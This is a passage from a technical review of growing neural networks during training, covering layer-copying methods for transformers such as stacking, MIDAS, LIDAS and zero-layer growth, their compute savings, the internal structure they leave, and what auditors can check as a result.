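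Growth helped most in ShallowFBCSPNet, where the program added nothing at 74.9% of its opportunities, compared with 3.5% in SCCNet and 0.7% in the Deep4Net substitute. Mounir and colleagues think this is because ShallowFBCSPNet's singular values spanned three to four powers of ten, which made good candidates easy to separate from bad ones. In the Deep4Net substitute the values were much closer together, so nearly every candidate passed. They propose using the rate of skipped additions to predict where growth will work, but three networks are too few to establish this, especially when one has no matched reference.

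A simpler explanation is that ShallowFBCSPNet works better with fewer filters. The median run had 26 filters when it was scored. Mounir and colleagues argue against this explanation because growing networks had no advantage on the smallest training sets, where excess width should do the most harm. A fixed network with 26 filters would have tested the explanation directly, but the study didn't include one. It also had no random-placement control, and the grown and published networks came from different code. Most of the same-session runs had too few batches to withhold any, so the program evaluated new units on the data it had fitted them to.

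### What an auditor can check in advance

An auditor can examine a fixed growth schedule before training begins. In Evci and colleagues' smaller imitation test, the hidden layer grew from 5 units to 10 in five growth steps, 200 training steps apart. The auditor would know the final shape in advance and could ask for checkpoints from before and after each growth step. Runs with different seeds would also have the same shape, though their units could learn different things.

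With a data-driven rule, the architecture is a result of training. The share of ShallowFBCSPNet runs that reached the full 40 filters rose from zero on a dataset with 16 training trials per run to 94% on one with 230. The seed can also change the result on the same data. De Lambilly and Duffner's grown CIFAR-10 networks varied by about 12% around their average size. The networks that only pruned varied by about 17%, so pruning can also make the final architecture unpredictable.

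The auditor can still check the rule and its limits beforehand, but a limit is useful only if it is tight. In the Growth Path, a budget of B limits each layer to B/0.05 units, not counting newborn ones. A budget of 100 therefore allows 2,000 units per layer, but the actual layers settled at about 200. When Jin and Li set the budget to the network's full width of 300, every run grew until a layer reached the storage limit of 768 units, and the run had to stop.

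Reproducing a data-driven architecture requires the data, their order and the seed, and sometimes these aren't enough. Świderski and Jastrzębska's search stops after a set time, so on a faster computer it could test more candidates and select a different layer. The training program should therefore log each decision, with the measurement that triggered it and the scores of the rejected options.

The Growth Path needs this log even when the network's size is stable, because the program can put a new unit in a dead unit's slot. Unit 17 in two checkpoints of the same shape may therefore be two unrelated units. By the end of the main Adam experiment, about 70% of the original units that had mattered for common images were gone. In a variant that puts original units to sleep instead of deleting them, a task with rare images woke 122 to 151 units under Adam, while a common task woke 3 to 8. Tests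 on common images alone would miss most of the units that rare images wake.

The measurements a growth rule uses can also help an auditor decide what to examine first. In one of Jin and Li's networks, removing the quarter of the first layer that received the most nutrient lowered accuracy by 21.5 points, compared with 5.3 for a random quarter. Removing the quarter of any layer that received the least nutrient lowered accuracy by at most 0.65 points. However, a unit that matters only in rare situations can have a low nutrient score, just as it can have low Fisher sensitivity.

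## Growing language models by copying layers

Engineers usually grow a language model by copying whole layers, on a schedule they set before training. They can insert a copy at any depth in a transformer because all its layers share one residual stream. The copy starts with trained weights instead of random ones.

Gong and colleagues introduced progressive stacking in 2019 for BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They trained a shallow BERT, put a copy of its layers on top of the originals, and continued training. Kim and colleagues used a variant called depth up-scaling for SOLAR 10.7B. They took two copies of a trained 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined the rest into a 48-layer model, so the middle 16 layers of the original appeared twice.

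In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared copying layers with other ways to enlarge a language model. They trained a model with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, enlarged it to 1.1 billion parameters in one step, and trained it on another 97.5 billion tokens. The table shows the speed-up over a model trained at full size from the start. A negative number means growth slowed training.

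| New weights | Deeper model | Wider model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of old weights | +49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned function of old weights | +48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros | +46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Copying layers did best, though two other depth methods came close. None of the width methods helped, but they may have been too simple. Yu and colleagues later saved compute by widening a model, but they also adjusted the optimiser state and learning rate of the new weights.

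Du and colleagues stacked four copies of a small model to make one with 7 billion parameters. It needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a conventionally trained model reached after 300 billion. In a longer test, a grown model with 410 million parameters was still ahead of a conventionally trained one after 750 billion tokens.

A copying rule specifies which layers to copy and where to put the copies. *Landscape-Aware Growing* (Karp, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) considers rules that duplicate one run of consecutive layers. To grow a 6-layer model to 9 layers, such a rule duplicates a run of three, which can start at any of the first four layers. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (Bu, 2025) compares three ways to double the number of layers. Repeating the whole stack (1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3) and repeating each layer in place (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3)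 performed almost identically. Repeating only the last layer (1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3) was consistently worse.

### Why copied layers separate

Copied layers avoid the symmetry that can keep two copies of a unit identical, because they are at different depths. The upper copy receives a residual stream that the lower copy has already changed. The lower copy's output also passes through the upper copy before reaching the loss, so the two copies also get different gradients.

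A residual stream with a single number x is enough to show this. Let each layer compute

x ← x + max(0, x + b)

and start with x = 1 and two copies of a layer with b = 1. The first copy raises x from 1 to 3, and the second raises it from 3 to 7. Adding 0.1 to the second copy's b gives a final value of 7.1, but adding 0.1 to the first copy's b gives 7.2, because the second layer doubles the change. The first copy's gradient is therefore twice as large, and a single step of gradient descent separates the two.

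Adam would mostly cancel a constant ratio like this one, as it does for unevenly split units. But in a real transformer, the gradients of two copied layers also point in different directions, because the layers process different vectors for every token. Engineers can therefore copy the optimiser state along with the weights, without adding noise.

*UpLoop* uses cosine similarity to measure how far the copies move apart. This is 1 for two sets of weights that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. In a model with 370 million parameters, the similarity between layers copied from the same source at the last growth step started at 1 and fell to an average of 0.383 by the end of training. The average for other pairs of layers was 0.024, so the copies had changed a great deal but were still recognisably related.

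Copying a layer usually changes the model's output immediately, because the copy adds a second contribution to the residual stream. The loss jumps and then recovers. Setting part of the new layer to zero can avoid the jump, but Bu argues that this can slow learning afterwards.

### The compute formula

Bu gives the training cost of a model that grows once as

compute = 6B(τN_small + (T − τ)N_large)

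Here B is the number of tokens in each training step, T is the total number of steps, and τ is the step at which the model grows. N_small and N_large are the parameter counts before and after growth. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of floating-point operations per parameter per token in training.

Dividing by the cost of full-size training, 6BTN_large, gives the share that the growing model uses:

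share = 1 − (τ/T)(1 − N_small/N_large)

Suppose a model is a quarter of its final size for the first half of training. The first half then uses 12.5% of the compute needed to train at full size throughout, and the second half uses 50%, for a total of 62.5%. Starting smaller or growing later saves more compute, but growing later also leaves less training for the full-size model. The formula can't determine whether the grown model ends up as good as one trained at full size from the start.

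Some papers report a speed-up and others a saving, and the same result looks larger as a speed-up. In Du and colleagues' test, training took 194 billion tokens instead of 300 billion, a 35% saving. This is also a 54.6% speed-up, because 300 billion is 54.6% more than 194 billion.

### MIDAS and LIDAS

In 2024, Saunshi and colleagues introduced MIDAS, which adds a few layers at a time to the middle of the model and leaves the first and last layers in place. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), Kapl, Angelis and colleagues reproduced MIDAS and proposed LIDAS, a variant that copies slightly different layers. Both added four layers at each growth step.

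The step from 8 to 12 layers shows the difference. The old layers are numbered 0 to 7, and the new copies are in parentheses.

| Method | Layers copied | Order in the 12-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| MIDAS | 0 to 3 | 0 1 2 3 (0 1 2 3) 4 5 6 7 |
| LIDAS | 2 to 5 | 0 1 2 3 4 5 (2 3 4 5) 6 7 |

MIDAS divides the model into blocks of four layers and copies the whole block just before the midpoint. With eight layers, this is the first block. LIDAS instead copies the four layers centred on the midpoint, two from each block. (The printed formula for LIDAS spans five layers, but the figure clearly shows four.) At the next step, from 12 layers to 16, the middle block is already centred, so both methods copy the same layers.

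Kapl and colleagues trained SmolLM models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 billion and 400 billion tokens, respectively. The larger model grows from 4 layers to 24 in six stages. The stage lengths are in the ratio 1:2:3:4:5:6 and total 170,000 steps, so the model trains for about 8,100 steps with 4 layers and 48,600 with 24. The learning rate then falls over a final 30,000 steps at full depth.

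The model averages 18.3 layers over the whole run, or 76% of its final depth. Its measured compute is a slightly higher percentage of the fixed model's, at 77.6%, presumably because the input and output layers stay the same size throughout.

The paper describes the same result as a 29% speed-up in one place and a 23% reduction in computation in another. The fixed model used 1.288 times as many operations as the grown one, which rounds to a 29% speed-up. The grown model therefore used 77.6% as many operations as the fixed one, a reduction of 22.4%. The paper's 23% seems to come from rounding 77.6% down to 77%. These figures count operations, and the time saved on real hardware could differ.

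### What the SmolLM experiments found

The next table compares the grown models with fixed ones. LN-Scaling is a fixed network that rescales the activations in each layer so that deep layers contribute more. The reasoning primitives are five small synthetic tasks, such as reading "o=23, k=3, t=13" and giving the value of o. Lower is better for loss, and higher is better for the other scores.

| Size and method | Loss | Questions from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
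|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M, fixed | 2.18 | 14.50 | 3.69 | 30.06 |
| 360M, LN-Scaling | 2.16 | 14.89 | 2.89 | 31.38 |
| 360M, MIDAS | 2.18 | 13.75 | 4.39 | 28.18 |
| 360M, LIDAS | 2.16 | 14.57 | 4.36 | 31.20 |
| 1.7B, fixed | 1.96 | 18.61 | 13.75 | 34.84 |
| 1.7B, LN-Scaling | 1.97 | 18.63 | 11.00 | 44.38 |
| 1.7B, MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.50 | 16.07 | 40.88 |
| 1.7B, LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.08 | 18.59 | 47.34 |

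At 1.7 billion parameters, the model grown with LIDAS matched the fixed model's loss with 22% less compute. It did much better on reasoning primitives and on maths word problems, where it beat the fixed model on five of the six sets. LIDAS had little effect on performance on questions that the model must answer from memory. An auditor who compared only the losses would have missed these differences.

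The gains are less consistent at 360 million parameters, where MIDAS had a lower average score than the fixed model on reasoning primitives. That average isn't very informative because it depends mostly on two of the five tasks. On the other three, the fixed model scored within six points of random guessing. Kapl and colleagues report that a second run of the smaller models supported their findings.

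Growth also isn't the only way to improve these scores. The paper says that the benefits of LN-Scaling disappear in the larger model, but LN-Scaling raised the score on reasoning primitives by 9.5 points, more than MIDAS did. However, it lowered the score on word problems.

Extra training on mathematical web pages widened LIDAS's lead in maths among the smaller models but narrowed it among the larger ones. Among the smaller models, LIDAS then scored 12.30 on word problems and the fixed model scored 8.10, so the gap grew from 0.7 points to 4.2. Among the larger models, LIDAS scored 24.60 and the fixed model scored 23.28, so the gap fell from 4.8 points to 1.3, though LIDAS was still 10 points ahead on reasoning primitives. At the larger size, a fixed model therefore seems able to learn some of what growth adds in maths quickly from suitable data.

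### Starting from zero or one layer

Bu starts with a transformer that has zero or one layers and adds more late in training. A zero-layer transformer has only its input and output layers, so it predicts the next token from the current one and its position. There are no layers between them to copy, so the new ones start with random weights. A one-layer model can grow by copying its layer or by adding layers with random weights, and both worked well.

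In the largest test, a GPT-2-style model grew from zero or one layer to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters after 80% of training. Its final loss was within 0.2% of the fixed model's. The zero-layer model has 0.15 billion parameters, so the formula gives a total compute of about 22% of a full run's, close to the fivefold speed-up Bu claims.

The claim fits the smaller model less well. The full model has 124 million parameters, and 39 million of them are already in the zero-layer version. The formula then gives 45% of the compute needed to train the full model from the start, or a speed-up of 2.2 times. Starting with no layers helps most when the layers hold nearly all of the final model's parameters.

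Since the full model trains for only the last fifth of the run, the first four fifths might have contributed nothing. To test this, Bu trained a full-size model from scratch for as many steps as the grown model trained after growth. The grown model ended with a clearly lower loss, so the earlier training had helped. But this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the small model, which is negligible at 7 billion parameters but exceeds the compute used after growth at 124 million.

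How late a model can grow also depends on the learning-rate schedule. Many runs use a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually from near the start. A GPT-2 model grown halfway through such a schedule did not catch up with the fixed model. A warmup-stable-decay schedule keeps the rate constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end. With this schedule, the model could grow as late as about 80% of the way through training and still catch up.

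While the learning rate was constant, a one-layer model needed about 30,000 steps to catch up after growing, whether it grew 10% or 60% of the way through training. Engineers can therefore measure the catch-up time in a short trial and schedule growth at least that many steps before the learning rate starts to fall.

In 150 runs with different starting sizes and growth times, starting with zero or one layer gave nearly the best trade-off between loss and compute. Separate tests found no benefit from growing in several stages. This seems to conflict with MIDAS's gradual approach, but Bu compares losses, while MIDAS mainly improves reasoning scores. A single large jump might not preserve that improvement.

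Growth from zero layers is an extreme case for an auditor. Checkpoints from the first 80% of training contain none of the final model's layers, so the auditor can study how those layers developed only from the last 20%.

### Using the savings to run layers twice

*UpLoop* uses the compute that growth saves to run some layers twice later in training. Its 16-layer model goes through four stages:

1. Train 4 layers for the first 9.7% of the tokens.
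2. Stack them to make 8 layers, and train these until 23.0%.
3. Keep the first two and last two layers and replace the middle four with three copies of themselves, for a total of 16. Train these until 44.3%.
4. Run a block of four middle layers twice on every pass, with the same weights each time. The model still has 16 layers but applies 20.

The stage lengths make the computation saved early exactly equal to the extra computation used later. The finished model has the same number of parameters as a fixed 16-layer model, and its training uses the same number of tokens and operations.

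At 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model had a loss of 2.398, compared with 2.433 for the fixed model. It averaged 27.52 on 22 tasks, compared with 22.99 for the fixed model, but two tasks account for more than half of that difference. In both, the model has to give the value of a variable. The fixed model's accuracy on these two tasks was 58.1% and 66.6%, and the looped model's was 91.1% and 91.2%. The gain on eight common-sense tasks was smaller, from 54.9% to 56.5%.

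A 370-million-parameter model grown by LIDAS without looping was trained on 20% more tokens with the compute that growth saved, so its total compute matched that of the fixed model. Its loss was 2.75, compared with 2.78 for the fixed model and 2.74 for *UpLoop*, so growth alone accounts for most of the improvement. After training, the looped model also needs about 20% more operations per token than the other two.

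### How reliable the savings are

The reported gains range from a few percent to a factor of five, partly because the studies control for different things. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made the most demanding comparison in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They tuned each architecture separately and used the best model size and amount of data for each one at a given budget.

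| Study | What the comparison holds equal | Compute advantage of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 7B | Final size and loss | 1.55 times |
| Kapl and colleagues, 1.7B | Final size and tokens, with nearly equal loss | 1.29 times |
| Bu, 7B | Final size and steps, with loss within 0.2% | About 5 times |
| Chen, Vegesna and colleagues | Loss, with the best size and data for each | 1.09 to 1.16 times |

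The first three studies compare the grown model with a fixed one of the same final size. A fixed model of a different size might do better on the same budget, in which case the comparison makes growth look more useful than it is. This may explain part of the large advantage Bu found. Bu trained Llama-style models on 50 tokens per parameter, while Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found that about 5 was best for their standard transformer. The two setups differ too much to compare these numbers directly.

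Bu raises a different objection, that earlier work, including that of Du and colleagues, leaves the compute used to train the small model out of its comparisons. This doesn't apply to Du and colleagues, who say they count it. Their small models trained on 10 billion tokens, each taking a quarter of the compute needed at full size, so the training was equivalent to 2.5 billion tokens at full size. That is too little to change a result of 194 billion tokens against 300 billion.

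Tuning can bias a comparison in either direction. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tested an extra operation between blocks of layers and found that its growing advantage with scale disappeared when they reused the standard transformer's settings. *UpLoop* keeps learning rates chosen for the fixed model, which may understate its benefit. Tuning the fixed model poorly would overstate the benefit.

The gain from growth seems to persist at larger scales. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues doubled the middle layers of their models partway through training. At 10¹⁸ operations, a standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match the grown model, and 1.19 times as much to match the same design without growth. Growth therefore contributed a factor of 1.30/1.19, or about 1.09. At 10²⁰ operations, the figures were 1.55 and 1.34, so growth contributed a factor of about 1.16, which means the grown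 model needed about 14% less compute than the same design without growth.

They then trained a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in their fits. Its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They had only a projection for a standard transformer at that scale, which implied a 1.8-fold advantage for the whole design, including the extra operation between blocks. They also project a 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵ operations, but that projection is far less certain because it assumes about 8,000 times the compute of the 7.4-billion-parameter run.

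The same model matched the estimated benchmark score of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, a 2020 language model, with roughly 20 times less compute. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues call this comparison only indicative because the training data and evaluation methods differed. Their own curves suggest that a standard transformer trained on the same data would need only about two to three and a half times the grown model's compute, so most of the 20-fold gap must come from other improvements, such as better data.

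### Released models that grew

The clearest documented case at large scale is LongCat-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters and public weights. According to *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), the team trained a 14-layer model from random weights, stacked two copies to make 28 layers, and continued training with the same learning-rate schedule. Layers 1 and 15 therefore began as copies, as did layers 2 and 16, and so on, which gives an auditor a simple lineage.

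The LongCat team used growth more to give the large model better starting weights than to save compute. The small model trained on tens of billions of tokens, while the main training run used about 20 trillion. If the small model used 50 billion tokens at half the usual compute per token, growth would save about 0.1% of the main run's compute. In the team's tests, the loss rose after stacking, then fell faster and ended below that of a model with random starting weights. They show this for a model with 6 billion active parameters, but not for LongCat-Flash, which has about 27 billion. They also found that training the small model for too long could make the large one learn less from each token.

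SOLAR 10.7B is another documented case, though it was grown from a model that had already finished its original training. FLM-101B grew during training, and in 2024 Du and colleagues knew of no other large language model that had used growth to speed up training. They note that FLM-101B's developers didn't train a fixed-size model for comparison, so we can't tell from its results how much growth helped.

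These cases are known only because the developers described them. An auditor can't tell from a finished model's shape whether it grew, so they would need the developer to supply the model's depth at each checkpoint and a record of which layers were copied.

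## What depth growth leaves inside a transformer

A transformer grown during training ends up with the same shape as one trained at a fixed depth, but its layers can divide the computation differently. Most of the evidence comes from language models grown with MIDAS or LIDAS, usually four layers at a time.

### How much the late layers do

In many fixed transformers, the second half of the layers changes the final output much less than the first half does. Researchers call this the curse of depth. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl and colleagues tested whether depth growth changes this pattern, mainly in 24-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters.

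They first used the Tuned Lens, a method for estimating what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. A transformer's last step converts the residual stream into a probability for each possible next token, but this step is suited to the stream as it is after the final layer. The Tuned Lens therefore trains a small adapter for each earlier layer, which converts the stream at that point into a suitable form:

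h′ = h + Wh + b

Here h is the residual stream after the layer, and W and b are the adapter's learned weights. The model stays frozen while the adapters train.

The test task was one of the reasoning primitives, in which the model gives the value of a variable. The fixed model reached about its final accuracy by layer 18, so its last six layers added little. In both grown models, accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. The researchers also compared each layer's five likeliest next tokens with the model's final five on 20 maths word problems. In the later layers, the lists overlapped less in the grown models than in the fixed one, so the grown models' last layers were still changing the prediction.

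Like a probe, the Tuned Lens can show that the answer is available at a certain layer, but not which layers compute it. The depth score tests this more directly by removing layers:

1. Choose a position in the text and remove one layer's contribution at that position and all earlier ones.
2. Measure the largest change in the model's predicted probabilities at later positions.
3. Average this over many examples, repeat it for every layer, and divide by the total so that the layers' shares add to 1.
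4. Use the shares to calculate a weighted average of the layer numbers.

Suppose removing layers 1 to 4 of a small model, one at a time, changes its output by 4, 3, 2 and 1 units. The layers' shares of the total change are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the depth score is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2. If the effects came in the opposite order, the score would be 3.

At 1.7 billion parameters, both grown models had higher depth scores than the fixed model on both datasets, especially on maths. The results were less clear at 360 million parameters, where the LIDAS model's score was no higher than the fixed model's on one of the two datasets.

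Greater use of late layers may not be why grown models do better at reasoning. LN-Scaling also raised the larger fixed model's score on reasoning primitives, but it lowered that model's depth score, and the model's early readings settled sooner than the ordinary fixed model's.

### Swapping and reversing layers

Kapl and colleagues also swapped runs of one, two, four or eight consecutive layers within the finished models. Without any further training, they then measured accuracy on the variable task and on Lambada, a word-prediction test.

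Swapping single layers did little harm to any of the models, except near the input. The fixed model's accuracy fell quickly as the swapped runs got longer, while the grown models lost relatively little from swaps of up to four layers. After swaps of eight-layer runs in the middle, the grown models still did better than random guessing, but the fixed model did not.

Reversing the order of four consecutive layers was much more harmful to the grown models. It did the most damage when those four layers were the last two of one growth block and the first two of the next. For example, layers 8 to 11 and 12 to 15 are two growth blocks:

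| Change | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| None | 8 9 10 11 12 13 14 15 |
| Swap the two blocks | 12 13 14 15 8 9 10 11 |
| Reverse four layers across the boundary | 8 9 13 12 11 10 14 15 |

The swap moves all eight layers but keeps six of the seven neighbouring pairs in order, while the reversal moves only four layers but keeps two of the pairs. A middle layer in a grown model plausibly depends more on which layer comes just before it than on its exact depth. Reversing the order of later layers harmed the fixed model fairly little, which is consistent with those layers making small, separate refinements.

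The paper's results don't support the claim in its appendix that the order of layers within a block is "comparatively flexible". Reversing the order of all the layers in a single block also did more harm than swapping pairs of layers.

### A pattern that repeats every block

The layers within a growth block also have different roles, and the same roles recur in the next block. This pattern appears in the ratio of the attention output's length to the length of the residual stream it joins. In the middle of the grown models, the ratio rises from the first layer of each block to the last, then drops at the start of the next block, a cycle the fixed model doesn't have.

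Removing layers one at a time gave similar results. Apart from the earliest layers, removing the second layer of a block caused the most disruption, often mainly in the next layer. The third layer of each middle block depended directly on the outputs of almost all earlier layers, so it may collect their results. These measurements are the largest effect across all examples and positions, so the typical effect could be much weaker.

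The best evidence that growth causes the cycle is that the cycle's length matches the block size. When Kapl and colleagues grew the 1.7-billion-parameter model three layers at a time, the attention ratio peaked at every third layer. In a smaller model grown eight layers at a time, the similarity in direction between the attention output and the residual stream peaked at every eighth layer.

### The resemblance to looped networks

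A looped network applies the same layers several times, so it repeats a cycle by design. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl et al., February 2026) compares the 1.7-billion-parameter LIDAS model with two looped models that also apply 24 layers in total. The fully looped model runs one block of four layers six times. The partly looped model has four separate layers at each end and runs a middle block of four layers four times.

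| Test | Fixed | Grown | Fully looped | Partly looped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy keeps rising in late layers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention follows a four-layer cycle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerates swapping single middle layers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The cycle is expected in the looped models, which reuse the same weights every four layers. It is more surprising in the grown model, whose copied layers could have become completely different. Kapl and colleagues suggest that growing from the middle lets the first and last layers specialise while the middle works like a loosely tied loop. This would explain why the grown model resembles the partly looped one in all three tests.

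If the middle of a grown model works like a loop, running it again might help. Repeating a block of four middle layers in finished grown models, with no further training, raised their accuracy to as much as twice its original level on a task that requires copying words from a list. The first extra pass gave the largest gain, accuracy usually peaked after the second, and further passes often lowered it. Repeating layers rarely helped the fixed model.

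Training with the extra pass also helped the grown model more than the fixed one. In one experiment, the models ran layers 8 to 11 twice during the last part of training. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 13.3% to 17.4% in the grown LIDAS model and from 10.6% to 12.6% in the fixed model.

The grown LIDAS model also learned from fewer examples during fine-tuning. On variable tasks that require following a chain of one or two assignments, it did better than chance after 64 examples, while the fixed model was still close to chance after 128.

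### Where induction heads come from

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl and colleagues traced individual attention heads through training. Their largest grown model had 3 billion parameters, and they used LIDAS to grow it from 4 layers to 36.

They focused on induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a text contains "Marta Okafor" and later "Marta", an induction head at the second "Marta" attends to "Okafor", the token that followed the first, and makes the model more likely to predict it again.

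The prefix-matching score measures this behaviour. The researchers generated 1,000 sequences, each with 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. Because the tokens were random, a model couldn't predict them from ordinary knowledge of language. For each token in the second half, the researchers measured the share of a head's attention that went to the token right after the earlier copy. The score is the average of these shares, so it ranges from 0 to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.01.

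The study traced the 12 highest-scoring of the finished model's 576 heads back through the growth steps to four heads in the starting four-layer model. Ten of the 12 descended from heads 9 and 10 in layer 2 (counting from zero), which both had high scores before the first growth step. The other two ancestors had low scores at first, and the behaviour developed later.

The growth rule explains where the strong heads are. When LIDAS grows a model from 4 layers to 36, four at a time, every fourth layer descends from the same starting layer. Each of the 64 starting heads therefore becomes nine heads with the same head number, spaced four layers apart. Ten of the 12 strongest heads come from two starting heads, whose 18 descendants, counting the originals, are about 3% of all the heads in the model.

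Ancestry alone doesn't determine how strongly a head shows the behaviour. Three copies of head 10 are among the strongest 12, but the original, which still scores high, is not. In total, eight of the 18 descendants are outside the strongest 12.

The looped model showed comparable repetition, with the same heads scoring highly on both passes through its repeated block, but the fixed model did not. The study also traced function-vector heads, which carry information about the task demonstrated by a prompt's examples. In the grown model, the 12 strongest of these descended from eight ancestors, and two of those ancestors together produced six of the 12. These heads appeared later in training than the induction heads and were less concentrated in a few families.

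### Disruption at growth steps

The early growth steps temporarily disrupted the induction behaviour. The average prefix-matching score of the strongest heads fell immediately after growth, then recovered quickly with further training. The exact speed of recovery is unknown because regular checkpoints were 2,000 training steps apart. Function-vector scores also fell and recovered.

In a 1.7-billion-parameter MIDAS model, the disruption was large enough that the model briefly predicted tokens worse later in a text than earlier. Language models usually predict better later in a text because they have more context. Kapl and colleagues measured this by subtracting the loss around position 500 from the loss around position 50, so a positive result means that predictions improve. Immediately after the model grew from 8 layers to 12, the result was about −0.72 nats.

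A plausible reason is that an induction head usually relies on another head in an earlier layer, which records the token before each position. Inserting layers between or below these heads changes their inputs. *Growing Transformers* (2025) reports a similar short disruption in nine-layer models grown by a different rule. Their training loss jumped each time a new group of layers was added, then fell rapidly.

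### What the heads contribute

A head can have a high prefix-matching score even if the model doesn't need it. To test whether the models need their high-scoring heads, Kapl and colleagues ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average. They ranked the heads by one of the two scores after excluding the top 2% on the other, because some heads score highly on both. They then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt, and separately measured how much the models' predictions improved over the course of a text.

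Ablating larger shares of the induction heads lowered both results more in the grown and looped models than in the fixed one. Function-vector heads still mattered more for the 19 tasks in all three models. On ordinary text, with 9% of the heads ablated, losing induction heads did more damage at later positions. In the grown and looped models, this damage eventually exceeded the damage from losing function-vector heads, but in the fixed model it didn't.

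Kapl and colleagues conclude that grown models rely more on induction heads. The conclusion is reasonable, but ablating the same percentage of heads in each model may not remove the same amount of induction behaviour. The grown model's strongest heads had higher scores than the fixed model's, so its larger drop could come partly from ablating stronger heads.

### Learning from context and learning in the weights

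A model learns in context when it uses information from its prompt without changing its weights. The 3-billion-parameter grown model did this better than the fixed one. The grown model was worse at predicting the early tokens of a text, especially the first eight, but better from around position 1,000 onward. Its lead on GSM8K grew with the number of worked examples in the prompt, reaching about 7 points with eight examples.

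To separate learning in context from learning in the weights, the researchers trained small models on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and a ninth image for the model to label. In the first experiment, every character had a permanent label, and the context always included other examples of the character in the ninth image, so the model could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

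Two tests then distinguished these strategies. One used characters absent from training and gave them new labels in each input, so the model could get the labels only from the context. The other used characters from training that didn't appear in the context, so the model had to rely on the labels it had learned.

Learning from context developed early in all the models, then gradually declined as they memorised the labels. A grown 12-layer model kept more of this ability than a fixed 12-layer model but was worse at remembering labels. The difference lasted long after growth ended. The model finished growing after 100,000 training steps, then trained at full depth until step 40 million.

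The comparison doesn't show that copying layers caused the difference. The grown model performed much like the four-layer model it started from, both in context and from memory, so it may have inherited its tendency to rely on context from that earlier stage. A useful control would start with the same four layers but grow by adding randomly initialized ones.

In the second experiment, the labels changed in every input, so memorising them was useless. The grown, looped and four-layer models learned to use the context earlier than the 12-layer fixed model, but all the models reached nearly 100% by the end.

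### How general the findings are

No independent group seems to have replicated these findings in language models yet. Ferdinand Kapl, Kaitlin Maile, Johannes von Oswald and Stefan Bauer co-wrote all three papers on language models. The two earlier papers also report nearly identical benchmark scores for their LIDAS models, so they probably studied the same ones. The largest model has 3 billion parameters, and each language-model result in the October study comes from one training run per method. The Omniglot results are more reliable in this respect, with four runs per model in the first experiment and eight in the second.

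The same four researchers also contributed to *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026), which grew two kinds of vision transformer and found partly different results. The grown masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, alternated between attending to the whole image and to small regions, in a cycle that matched the four-layer growth blocks. The cycle persisted through long training at full depth, even as the weights of copied layers became less similar. The main versions grew by copying their last four layers, so the cycle isn't limited to growth from the middle. The grown DINOv3 model instead moved from local to global attention at an earlier depth than its fixed-depth counterpart.

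The findings about late layers apply less well to image models. In grown image models, removing many of the later layers changed the layers after them less than in fixed models. Information useful for tasks was also easier to extract from the middle layers. This seems to be the opposite of the language-model result, though the tasks and measurements differ.

Speech models provide some independent but limited support. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Fast Speech Foundation Model Distillation Using Interleaved Stacking*, grew a model from 3 layers to 12 by placing each copy directly after its original. After training, most of the copies they examined produced activations similar to their originals'. But neighbouring layers were also similar in a fixed-depth model, so growth accounts for only part of this. This placement rule produces groups of similar neighbours instead of a repeating cycle, so an auditor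 needs to know the growth rule to know which layers to compare.

### Consequences for analysis

Nobody seems to have tested these findings in an audit, so their practical consequences are inferences. An auditor shouldn't assume that the late layers of a grown language model matter little. Someone who studied only the first 18 layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter model would miss computation that affects its answers. A probe on a middle layer could also predict the final answer less well than it would in a fixed model. The results for image models are a reason to measure depth use in each case instead of assuming that late layers matter a lot.

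Repeated structure could speed up the search for important components. An auditor who finds a strong induction head in a LIDAS model can check the same head number every four layers above and below it. The auditor should also ablate all the copies together, because the others might compensate if only one is removed. The rest of the model still needs checking, since two of the 12 strongest heads came from ancestors that showed little sign of induction at first.

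Capability tests should include long prompts with several examples, because the advantage of grown models can be small or absent with short ones. If other people can obtain the weights, the auditor should also test the model with its middle blocks repeated, since they could do this without any training and it might give much higher accuracy than the standard model on some tasks. The auditor should also test fine-tuning, because a grown model may need fewer examples to learn a new ability.

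The auditor should also record when they tested each checkpoint, because a model tested just after a growth step could appear to lack an ability that soon returns. Testing before the step, immediately after it and again once the loss has recovered would distinguish a temporary disruption from a lasting change.

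## Following a unit or feature across a growth step

To compare test results from before and after a growth step, an auditor has to know which parts of the larger network correspond to which parts of the smaller one. Probes and ablations can mislead an auditor who assumes that each part kept its number and role. Methods that compare learned features require less tracking of these correspondences, but researchers developed them on networks that didn't grow.

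### When layer 16 becomes layer 20

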